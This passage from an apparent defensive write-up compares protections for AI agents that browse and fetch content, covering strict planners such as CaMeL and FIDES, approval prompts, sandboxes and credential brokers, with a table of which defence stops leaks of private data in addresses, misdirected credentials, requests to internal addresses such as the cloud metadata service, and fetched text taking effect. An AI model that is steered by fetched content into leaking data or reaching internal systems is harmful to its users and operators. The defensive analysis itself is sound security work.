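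Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the losses are smaller with stronger models. This partly answers the objection, because a better planner makes fewer mistakes with variables and unseen data. But it doesn't help when the agent must follow an installation guide whose steps can't be known in advance. Someone has to decide whether to trust the guide's author, and a more capable planner can't decide that from the user's request alone.

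OpenAI's approach asks for confirmation only at dangerous steps, which allows more tasks but has the usual weaknesses of approval prompts. A strict design makes more sense for an agent that handles payroll, where a failed task wastes a few minutes and a successful attack could cost a great deal. For an agent that plans holidays from public websites, the tasks a strict design blocks may matter more than the attacks it prevents.

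### Which defence stops which failure?

Most of these designs do little to stop requests to internal addresses, because a request can reach the wrong machine without carrying any secret. A sandbox can block them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocks the AWS metadata address and stops OpenClaw from looking for keys there. Other kinds of AWS credentials remain available inside the sandbox, so this protects only against theft from the metadata service.

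The table applies to defences that the operator has set up correctly. "Reduces" means the defence stops some attacks or limits the damage they do.

| Defence | Private data in the address | Credentials sent to the wrong host | Request to an internal address | Fetched text or code takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Prevents for the secrets it holds | Prevents for the secrets it holds | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
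| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves untouched | Reduces |
| CaMeL with policies | Prevents if the policies cover web requests | Leaves untouched | Reduces | Prevents added actions, but not false answers |
| FIDES with correct labels | Prevents, apart from small indirect leaks | Leaves untouched | Reduces | Prevents consequential actions, but not false answers |
| Rule of Two | Prevents if the agent has no private data or can't send anything out | Leaves untouched | Reduces | Reduces |
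| Site limits in a browser | Reduces | Leaves untouched | Prevents if the lists exclude internal sites | Reduces |
| User approval at the harmful step | Reduces | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Reduces |
| Binding each credential to its host | Leaves untouched | Prevents | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched |
| Public-index rule | Reduces | Leaves untouched | Reduces | Leaves untouched |
| Filter that connects only to checked public addresses | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Prevents | Leaves untouched |
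| Isolated model loading | Reduces | Reduces | Prevents if the loader has no network | Reduces |
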